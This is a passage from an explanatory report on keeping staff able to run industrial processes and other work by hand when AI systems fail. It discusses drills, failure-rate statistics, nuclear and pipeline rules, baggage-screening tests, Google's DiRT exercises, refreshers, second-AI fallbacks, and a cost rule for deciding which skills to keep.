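|---|---|---|
| Time to safe control | Minutes from losing the AI until the process is back within its limits and has stayed there for ten minutes | Leaving out crews that never got control makes the average look better |
| Correct diagnoses | Share of cases in which the crew named the real cause before acting | A crew can fix the fault by luck, for example by restarting everything |
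| Missed cases | Share of the real problems, mixed in with harmless ones, that staff overlooked | Staff can catch everything by flagging everything, so false alarms count too |
| Calibration | How sure people were of each answer, compared with how often they were right | A few answers per person are too few to judge |

Calibration is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. If an operator is 90% sure of each of 20 diagnoses, about 18 should be right. If only 12 are, she is overconfident and may act on a wrong diagnosis without calling for help. An equally rusty operator who knows she is rusty is a safer fallback.

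Trainers can also ask people before the drill how well they expect to do, then compare their answers with the results. This would be an easy way to test Macnamara and colleagues' theory about hidden skill loss.

### Finding a fair comparison

The plant also needs a baseline for how long the job takes, ideally measured before the AI arrives. It can write two scenarios of similar difficulty, A and B. Half the crews do A before the AI arrives and B afterwards, and the other half do B first and then A. That way nobody meets the same fault twice, and a difference in difficulty between the scenarios won't be mistaken for a loss of skill.

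A plant that already has the AI has missed this chance. It can compare its crews with people who still practise, perhaps at another site without AI, though those people may have had different training or run simpler equipment. Old incident logs are a poor substitute because they include the routine faults that the AI now handles.

Even a good baseline goes out of date. The plant may have added alarms since measuring it. The study of Polish endoscopists had a baseline too, but their patients and workload changed while the researchers were measuring. Having a few crews work without AI throughout helps, because any other changes at the plant should affect them as well.

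### Lost skill or lost tools

Before the plant adopted the AI, its operators may have had simple software that grouped repeated alarms. If the plant scrapped that software, a crew may be slow more because it lacks the software than because it has lost skill. To find out, the plant can give the old software to some crews, chosen at random, and only the bare alarm list to the others, let them all practice for half a day, and then retest them on a new fault.

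In this invented example, before crews had the AI, they used the old tools and took an average of 15 minutes to find the cause of a fault.

| Crews | First drill without AI | After half a day of practice |
|---|---|---|
| With the old tools | 25 minutes | 16 minutes |
| With the bare alarm list | 40 minutes | 31 minutes |

The crews with the old tools are ten minutes slower than before, and missing software can't explain that. Nearly all of this loss disappears after half a day of practice, so the crews were probably rusty and hadn't forgotten much. The old tools save 15 minutes in both drills, so the plant should bring them back, because practice doesn't make up for their absence.

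If the crews with the old tools had stayed at 25 minutes, that could have meant that the operators never learnt the skill or that the plant had become harder to run. Comparing long-serving operators with newer ones would help show which, since a harder plant should slow down both. Some crews should also take the second drill without practice in between, because the first drill is itself practice and people get over the surprise of losing the AI.

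### How many drills are enough

Suppose crews fail a share *f* of drills. The chance that they get through *n* drills without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *f* at which this chance drops to 5%:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
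| 59 | 5% |

In the earlier calculation of uncovered hours, the newer AI was an improvement only if the fallback failed less than 25% of the time. It would take eleven perfect drills to establish a failure rate that low, though ten would come close. Ten would be enough to rule out the 40% failure rate of the unpractised staff, who would have only a 0.6% chance of passing them all.

Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or 93 with one. Even a good crew that fails only 2% of the time has just a 30% chance of completing 59 drills without a failure.

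The drills also have to be independent. If five crews do 12 drills each, the 60 results are not independent, because a strong crew will tend to pass all of its drills and a weak one to fail several. If results within a crew have a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, the 60 drills provide about as much evidence as 60 / (1 + 11 × 0.3), or 14, independent ones. Passing all 60 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. Sixty alarms in a single drill provide even less evidence, because they come from one pump and one crew.

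Few plants can run 59 drills, but they can learn more from each drill by recording how long it takes. Suppose that on another task, with a limit of 60 minutes, crews averaged 30 minutes in ten drills before the AI was introduced and 42 minutes in ten drills now, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes both times. All 20 drills could easily be passes, even though the crews have slowed by 12 minutes (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 21). By comparing times, the plant can detect the decline before any crew fails.

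### Results that look too good

More drills won't help if the plant keeps using the same scenario, because the crews will remember the answer. Repeating a scenario is fine for teaching people where the emergency phone numbers are, but it is misleading as a test of diagnosis, since a real fault may be one that nobody has rehearsed. That may be why practice with puzzling readings didn't seem to help Casner's pilots.

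Drills that rely on volunteers can understate the failure rate. Suppose half the operators would fail 2% of drills and the other half 40%, so that the plant's true failure rate is 21%. If only the better half feels confident enough to volunteer, the measured rate will be 2%. Managers can introduce the same bias, even with good intentions, by scheduling the drill for a day when their best crew is on shift.

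Some people will also use AI when they aren't supposed to, as 35% of the control group did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study. If the same share of operators secretly consulted a chatbot that was always right, a true failure rate of 40% would appear as 26%. The plant should decide before the test whether phones count as part of the fallback. A chatbot on a phone may well keep working during a control-room outage, but a crew that needs it still depends on a second AI, which the plant could also lose.

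### Requalifying nuclear operators

American nuclear reactor operators already have to prove their skills regularly. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires both time on the job and tests. To keep an active licence at a power reactor, an operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Someone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties.

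Every operator also follows a retraining programme of up to two years, with a comprehensive written exam and an operating test every year. In the standard programme, operators practise certain tasks at the controls or in a simulator. Each year these include controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand during startup and shutdown, and dealing with a loss of electrical power. Every two years, operators also practise responding to the failure of an automatic control system. They must also keep up with changes to the plant, which practice alone wouldn't teach them. If the tests reveal a weakness, the operator gets extra training.

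An organisation that uses AI could copy much of this, but the shift rule alone would not be enough. An operator can meet it by spending 56 hours a quarter at the controls while the automation does most of the work, and so get little practice. The tests and listed tasks matter more for a fallback.

Plants also have some freedom in how they apply the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the operators, can approve a plant's own training programme in place of the standard lectures, tasks and evaluations, but the exam and the yearly test remain compulsory. The Commission used to run an exam that each operator had to pass during the six-year licence. In 1993 it proposed to drop this requirement (Federal Register, 1994). Plants now normally test their own operators, though the Commission may run the tests instead. This is cheaper, but a plant that needs its operators back at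 work has some reason to set an easy exam.

The regulation sets out what operators must do but provides no evidence of how well those requirements work. It is a useful model of what a serious testing programme contains, but an organisation can't use it to work out how much skill seven shifts a quarter preserve.

### False bombs in airport baggage

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she spots it. She learns straight away whether the software added the threat. The test also gives her practice, which matters because real bombs are extremely rare and people are worse at finding things they seldom see.

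*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the results show how well the screeners spotted threats by eye.

To check whether scores on the false images reflected how well screeners detect real items, the researchers compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than for the false images, so an airport shouldn't assume that a screener who spots 90% of the false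 images would spot 90% of real items.

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many images an airport needs to tell good screeners from bad ones. Their measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. It rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

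Here *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is how many times longer the new one is. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Reaching 0.9 took 481.

These numbers suggest that a few drills are unlikely to grade individual operators reliably. If each drill were only as informative as one false image, ten drills would have a reliability of about 0.2. A half-hour drill surely provides more information than a single button press, but probably not enough to make ten drills reliable. Plants that run only a few drills should therefore use them to judge their fallback as a whole and be wary of ranking people by the results.

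The test also became less useful as scores rose. In the last six months, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, because most screeners scored close to full marks and differed less. They may have become better at the job, or they may have recognised the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score gets near 90%. A plant whose crews pass every drill has the same problem and should make the drills harder.

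The test images also need to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners judged a sample of 600 false images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as an object too large for its tray. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the bombs. At many European airports, a screener whose score on these images falls below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

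Organisations that use AI for triage or risk assessment could borrow the method by slipping old cases with known outcomes into the daily queue, hiding the AI's answer, and recording what staff decide. This would produce far more data than occasional drills. The method would suit inspection lists better than a control room, where a false alarm could distract operators from a real one.

### Breaking things on purpose at Google

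Google tests whole teams by deliberately causing failures. Its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) began in 2006 and grew out of role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2012, gives the best account of how it works. Once a year, over several days, Google broke live systems and barred key experts and managers from helping.

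Keeping the experts out is the part of the test most relevant to skill. A team can seem competent for years because everyone phones the same person, much as a team with AI can seem competent because everyone asks the AI. When Google simulated an earthquake near its California headquarters, a system for tracking internal approvals switched over successfully, but all the key approvers were at headquarters, cut off from the rest of the company.

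Google's exercises also tested whether people could use its written plans. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 tried to join in the next one, and the company discovered that the call could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed to buy diesel but couldn't find the procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

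Google let teams skip having a service deliberately broken in a test if they declared in advance that it would fail, but not if they declared that it would pass. A similar rule would work well for drills with AI switched off. A department that admits it can't work without AI has already told managers what they need to know, so only departments that claim they can would have to run the drill.

Google's exercises took hundreds of people away from other work, and some caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the damage, a team of experts reviewed each test beforehand, prepared a way to undo it, and watched from a command centre. Google started with small tests that caused no disruption, which would be sensible for drills with the AI turned off too.

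DiRT is better at finding weak points than at measuring skill. The jump from one person to more than 100 shows that people learnt where the plan was, but it is little evidence of how they would diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Google Cloud describes the programme as a regular practice. InfoQ recommends that engineers who use AI in incidents do similar exercises, as well as simulations and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency without touching equipment.

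### Could a plant run for 72 hours without AI?

A more ambitious proposal would require a chemical plant to prove it can run safely for 72 hours without AI. The plant would decide in advance which signs of trouble mean switching the AI off, and who may do it. It would also set a target time for operators to stabilize the process, such as 30 minutes. When the AI was switched back on, it would at first only give advice while people kept control.

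The test is useful mainly because it is long. Three days cover nine eight-hour shifts, so the plant couldn't rely on its best crew. Operators would have to hand over to each other without the AI's summary, and they would get tired. Work that the AI normally does would pile up. A half-hour drill wouldn't test any of this, or the kind of lasting difficulty that the Ukrainian power companies faced.

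One successful 72-hour run would be weak evidence by itself, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. It also may not test much. If a plant has a hard incident every ten days on average, 74% of 72-hour runs won't include one. Trainers would have to add simulated faults, which are awkward to run alongside a live process.

It also isn't clear why the limit should be 72 hours. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days, and a supplier that ends a contract may never restore service. The right limit depends on how long the plant could be without its AI and whether it could shut down instead.

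The proposal includes a hypothetical tabletop exercise in which a distillation column's AI starts to behave strangely. The participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, then realise that it could take much longer, and a junior operator admits to never having run it without the AI. This is plausible, but a hypothetical exercise can't show how long a real crew would take. A real tabletop exercise couldn't fully show it either, because people would be estimating how fast they could work.

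A cheaper approach would be to measure skill with frequent short drills and test staffing and handovers with an occasional long run. The long run could begin with one unit that the plant can safely shut down.

### What the rules require

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to "lose manual skills needed for managing systems during AI failures".

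CISA and its partners recommend that every process using AI have a way back to traditional automation or manual control. Operators of critical infrastructure should decide how badly the AI has to perform before they stop using it, and agree with suppliers on when operators can turn AI features off. Their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies suggest keeping staff competent by training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

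A manual fallback is of little use if nobody can carry it out, and the agencies don't ask anyone to test whether staff still can. Their section on testing covers the AI. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures and would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25%, maintenance costs fell by 15% and the equipment worked 10% more effectively. The company could meet all three targets while its maintenance staff forgot how to judge a generator's condition for themselves.

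The agencies expect people to keep some skill by staying involved in decisions, which they say "maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency". But an operator who approves the AI's suggestions gets very little practice unless she forms her own view before seeing them. According to InfoQ, the American standards agency NIST found in 2026 that researchers had done too little work on how people and AI systems influence each other over time.

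The guidance is also voluntary, as is much cybersecurity advice. Such advice fairly often recommends keeping the ability to run systems by hand. According to a summary by GovWhitePapers, one example is CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), a fact sheet written with the FBI and two other agencies.

Some industries have binding rules, written with ordinary automation in mind. The nuclear rules in force in August 2026 come closest to requiring a test of manual skill, because operators must show every year that they can carry out a broad sample of tasks. The nuclear rules don't require anyone to switch off an AI.

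American pipeline companies have a more limited duty. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to test, at least once a year, an internal communication plan for running the pipeline manually. A state version published by Justia also requires a yearly test of any backup control system. These tests should show whether control room staff can reach the people they need and whether the spare computers work. But the rules cover the plan and the equipment, so a company might comply without measuring how well its staff can run the pipeline by hand.

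## Keeping the skills, or needing fewer of them

If a drill shows that staff can't do the job without the AI, the organisation can give them more practice or change the fallback so that it takes less skill. Software engineers face a similar choice with backup code. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explains why Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks.

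Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show a shipping time for every product. The database that held these times was too slow for so many requests, so each web server got a cache, a store of recent results. If the cache failed, the server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the servers' queries overwhelmed the database. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses, which needed the same database, stopped work worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping times.

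Jacob Gabrielson, the engineer who wrote the article, argues that a rarely used fallback is hard to test and can hide a fault for years. It starts running when other things are already going wrong, and by then the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. He would usually put the effort into making the main system more reliable. If a fallback is essential, he advises engineers to "exercise it as often as possible in production", meaning in the live system.

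The argument doesn't apply fully to a control room, because people, unlike code, can improvise. Gabrielson accepts that airport staff need whiteboards for when the display boards fail. But people can be overloaded much as Amazon's database was. If an AI sorts 300 alerts an hour and the two people on shift can sort 40 (invented figures), no amount of practice will let them keep up.

### Practising on real cases

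An organisation could follow Gabrielson's advice by giving staff a random share of real cases without the AI's answer. He suggests something similar for software: running the main method and the backup all the time and choosing randomly between their results. A supervisor can still watch the AI's output while staff work, as in a drill. Staff practise on the plant as it is today, so they also learn about new pumps and rerouted pipes. Random selection stops them from picking the easy cases, but most cases are routine, so trainers would still need to add some hard ones.

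None of the studies of pilots, programmers or endoscopists tested such a scheme. The simple model of practice and forgetting, which uses invented constants, suggests that the first few manual cases matter most. At the model's faster rate of decay, doing 20% of cases by hand instead of 10% raises skill by 0.16, while going from 20% to 50% adds only another 0.13.

The drawback is that people handle some cases worse than the AI would. In the Norwegian clinics, less experienced endoscopists found polyps in about eight more patients out of every 100 after AI was introduced. If the AI caused that difference, switching it off for a tenth of patients would mean missing polyps in about eight of every 1,000 patients. A hospital would find that hard to justify, particularly as doctors could practise on recorded videos instead. A water company would risk much less by letting its engineers rank a tenth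 of its pumps without AI.

### What a refresher preserves

Refreshers avoid this problem because people can do them in a simulator. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, most of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and in the third week they all tried to start the plant again without help.

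In the practice refresher, students started the plant four times and could use the manual. In the test refresher, students had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. Other students did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. The table shows the share of possible mistakes that each group made in the third week.

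| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Some steps depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who had practised made about half as many mistakes as those who had no refresher. The results were weakest for the task in which students had to check temperatures before choosing their next steps. The three refreshers taken together did not clearly reduce mistakes on that task (*p* = 0.085), although practice did better than the test. Of the three tasks, it is the closest to diagnosing a fault, which is the skill a fallback depends on most, so refreshers may help least with that skill.

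Frank and Kluge think a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. This is a strange conclusion from their results, since the test and the practice both took about 30 minutes, and students practised in groups of four but took the test one at a time. The comparison also can't show whether practice worked better because of the extra attempts or because of the manual. An organisation shouldn't assume a drill with the AI switched off is enough to keep people in practice. It could follow each drill with a few more runs, with the procedure at hand.

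Two earlier experiments in Kluge and Frank's *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) suggest that written tests are a poor substitute. People who did exercises or answered questions about the procedure remembered it, but their ability to carry it out still declined somewhat. An operator might therefore pass a yearly written exam and still have trouble starting the plant.

All these people were novices who had just learnt one procedure, and Frank and Kluge warn against applying their results to gaps of months or years. There is a little evidence from industry. *What should I do now?* describes field studies of two short refreshers in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality. The paper reports only that both refreshers had the potential to counteract skill decay.

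Refreshers take fairly little time. An operator who practised ten procedures for half an hour each every three months would spend 20 hours a year on them. But nobody has shown that three months is the right interval for experienced staff.

### Judging before the AI does

Staff could also write down their own judgement of a case before they see the AI's. An operator would record the likely cause of the alarms and how sure she is before reading the AI's answer. She would practise making the judgement herself and still have the AI's help with the case. If the two disagree, she has a reason to look again. The records would also show whether her accuracy was falling, without a separate drill.

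The evidence for this is indirect. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who asked the AI for answers performed worse while those who asked for hints did not, but participants chose for themselves how to use it. Rustell's suggestion that graduates do their own check first is an engineer's untested advice.

The main drawback of having operators judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the time it takes. At four minutes a case, an operator with 30 cases a shift would spend two hours on her own judgements. Doing this for one case in five, chosen at random, would take 24 minutes. In an emergency the delay could be dangerous, so she should be free to skip this step. Busy operators may also type in any guess to get to the AI's answer. They are less likely to do so if somebody later tells them how the case turned out. Where possible, that feedback should be based on the real outcome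 rather than the AI's answer, because an operator who treats the AI's answer as correct will learn its mistakes.

### Assistance that leaves something to learn

Another approach is to design the AI so that people learn while they use it. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried this with driving. In ordinary shared control, a computer blends its steering and braking with the driver's. The driver may then do well without knowing which of her inputs were wrong.

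Their system estimates how much a driver could learn in each situation:

learnability = expected result with help − expected result without help

The learnability estimate is low where a driver would do about equally well with or without help, because the situation is too easy or because help wouldn't save her. The system compares possible paths a few steps ahead, giving equal weight to their average learnability and to how well they accomplish the task, and steers the driver towards the best one. It also helps less where there is more to learn. If the computer normally supplies 80% of the control and learnability is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its share falls to 40%.

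Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half raced and half practised parallel parking. The researchers split each group equally between the new system, ordinary blending and practising alone, so only ten people used each method for each task. Everyone drove without help before and after the practice, so the researchers could measure how much their unaided driving improved.

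| | Compared with ordinary blending | Compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Lap times improved about five times as much | Driving became smoother and closer to an expert's, with about half as many collisions during practice, but lap times improved less |
| Parking | Up to seven times the improvement, mainly from unfamiliar starting angles | Significantly fewer collisions during practice |

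The system seems to offer a reasonable compromise between safety and learning, though people who raced alone improved their lap times most, and people who parked with ordinary blending had the fewest collisions in practice. The ratios may also be less impressive than they sound, because they don't show how large the improvements were. A ratio of seven could mean improvements of one second and seven seconds, or of a tenth of a second and seven tenths.

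The paper describes its purpose as reducing skill atrophy, but its participants were still learning. The experiment lasted about an hour and had no later test, so it can't show whether the system would keep an expert in practice for years. The measure of learnability is also only a guess at where people learn. A situation far beyond a driver's ability could still score high if she failed completely alone and succeeded easily with help.

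Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending the idea to programming, where the AI could supply a single line instead of a whole function. An AI for triage might point the engineer to a useful chart and leave the diagnosis to them. Someone would have to build this and estimate where each hint helps. The researchers collected 272 attempts by 17 novice drivers for parking alone, and faults in a chemical plant are much rarer and more varied than parking attempts.

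### Making the job smaller

An organisation can also make the fallback easier. The most drastic way is to stop the process automatically whenever the AI is unavailable. This takes almost no skill at the time, and Bainbridge recommended it for processes that are cheap to stop. But somebody later has to restart the plant, a rare task with many steps that Frank and Kluge's students forgot within weeks. A plant that relies on shutdown therefore still has to keep its operators practised at start-up.

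A less drastic option is to offer a simpler service, which engineers call graceful degradation. AWS's *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes how a service can keep accepting customers' requests while its main database is down by queueing them. An organisation that uses AI to rank inspections could let the less urgent ones wait.

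A plant can give its operators more time by running more slowly. In the earlier example of a vessel that lost its cooling, halving the heat whenever the AI was off would give them about 56 minutes instead of 28. They might also face fewer alarms. But the plant loses output, and while that loss is small for an outage of a few hours, it may be unacceptable for one of several weeks.

When staff have to rank similar cases, a printed scorecard can replace much of their judgement, provided they can still recognise the signs it lists. It won't help much when sixty alarms go off from a cause nobody has seen before.

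### A second AI as the fallback

A second AI from another supplier seems like the easiest solution, because it keeps the quality of the work high and requires nothing new from the staff. Charlie Dai, an analyst quoted in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, recommends using several models, along with fallback workflows. How much a second AI helps depends on why the first one is unavailable.

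| Why the first AI is missing | Does a second one help? |
|---|---|
| Its supplier has an outage or ends the contract | Yes, if the plant has tested the switch |
| A network or data centre fails | Only if the second AI doesn't need the same one |
| Staff no longer trust its judgement | Partly, because the second AI may make the same mistake |
| An intruder has altered the plant's data | No, if both AIs read that data |
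| A regulator or the plant's own managers order all AI off | No |

Two AI suppliers can depend on the same network. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025 a fault there disrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT and reportedly Anthropic's Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) at first suspected an attack, but the cause was a file that had grown larger than expected. A plant with one AI from OpenAI and another from Anthropic could have lost both.

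On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other. SpaceX, which owns Grok, blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to other companies that use its computers. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, ITPro notes, so the same failure may have affected Claude. But according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem, OpenAI reported a routing error, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

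Some people speculated that users who lost Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, this would be the same kind of failure as Amazon's in 2001, with everyone turning to one backup at once. Using several suppliers also didn't fully protect the programming tool Cursor. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says the company blamed its own disruption that day on the problems at Grok and Claude.

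Even a small overlap between outages matters. Suppose each of two AIs is down for 0.2% of the year, or 17.5 hours. Both would be down at once for about two minutes a year if their outages were independent, but for about 1.8 hours, roughly 50 times as long, if a tenth of each one's outage time came from a shared cause. To make outages more independent, AWS gives its groups of data centres separate power and networks, and avoids changing the software in more than one group at the same time. A plant could get some of this independence by running a smaller model on its own computers, which would keep working without an outside network or supplier.

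The two AIs may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote could account for its lower score, but the 87% is hard to explain unless the models share mistakes.

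*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is smaller and less conclusive. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some confident errors, but too few to rule out chance. Flawed questions could also make good models appear to share a mistake. All three papers used exam-style questions, so they can't show how often two AIs would blame the same healthy pump, but they give operators a reason not to treat agreement between two AIs as proof. Disagreement is more useful because it means at least one of them is wrong.

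A second AI can't protect the plant if an intruder has changed the instrument readings, since both would rely on the same false numbers. It also doesn't help if a regulator orders all such systems off. When ChatGPT was blocked in Italy in 2023, people could still switch to another supplier, but a broader order would leave only people and simpler tools.

A second AI also makes manual work rarer. Staff would no longer get practice during ordinary outages and would take over only when both AIs failed. These outages are likely to include the worst ones, such as those caused by an attack.

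### The case for letting a skill go

People needn't keep every skill that an AI takes over. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to get the benefits of automation. Practice takes time that staff could spend on work the AI can't do. If the AI is clearly better, having people handle some cases also leads to worse decisions in those cases. If the work can wait, staff can postpone it until the AI is back, or relearn how to do it if the AI never returns. For example, a company that ranks its pump inspections once a month loses little if the ranking comes ten days late.

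This argument fails for tasks that can't wait. An operator who has 28 minutes to restore the cooling can't spend two weeks relearning how. Penttinen also sees a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, because they can't respond if the automation fails. The work of the accountants he studied could usually wait for some weeks, but relearning it took about two years. People can safely lose the skill for a task only if they can relearn it before the delay does serious harm, which depends on having manuals, old cases or somebody who can teach them.

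A compromise is to keep the skill in a few people, which costs less than training everyone. They can handle urgent cases and teach the others during a long outage. But a small group is easy to lose, as the Finnish firm found when the one accountant who kept up with the tax rules left.

### A rule for deciding

A rough calculation can help an organisation decide which skills to keep. Let *n* be the number of serious outages a year, *L* the length of each in hours, and *W* the hours the task can wait without harm. Let *R* be the hours it would take staff to relearn the task once an outage began. The harm starts after *W* hours and ends when the AI returns or the staff have relearnt the work. If each of those hours costs *h*, and staff who had kept in practice would prevent a share *e* of that harm, practice is worth its yearly cost when

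*n* × *h* × *e* × (the smaller of *L* and *R*, minus *W*) > yearly cost of practice

If *W* is longer than either *L* or *R*, the bracket is zero or negative and the organisation can let the skill go.

All the values in this example are invented. The chemical plant expects to lose its AI for 72 hours once every two years. Its operators have half an hour before a fault does harm, and would need two weeks to relearn triage. Poor triage costs €4,000 an hour, and practice would prevent 60% of that. The yearly saving is therefore

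0.5 × 4,000 × 0.6 × (72 − 0.5) = €85,800

Giving 12 operators 40 hours of practice each per year costs €24,000 at €50 an hour, so the plant should keep the skill. The next table uses different assumptions.

| Change | Yearly saving from practice | Worth €24,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | €85,800 | Yes |
| Outages last 12 hours | €13,800 | No |
| The plant can shut down safely, which limits the harm to €1,000 an hour | €21,450 | No |
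| A second AI covers 80% of outages | €17,160 | No |
| A second AI covers 80% of outages, and the rest do twice the harm | €34,320 | Yes |

Whether a second AI or a safe shutdown makes practice unnecessary depends heavily on the outages that remain, as the last row shows, and an organisation will usually know least about those. Averages are also a bad guide when a mistake could kill people. For such tasks, the plant should either have an automatic system that makes it safe or keep its operators in practice, even if the calculation comes out slightly against it.

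The rule also undervalues practice because it counts only the hours when the AI is unavailable, while practised staff also catch some of the AI's mistakes when it is running. *e* is a guess until the plant runs drills, and *R* will change over time. Two weeks may be enough to retrain operators who used to do triage by hand, but their successors will need longer, and by then the plant may have nobody left to teach them.
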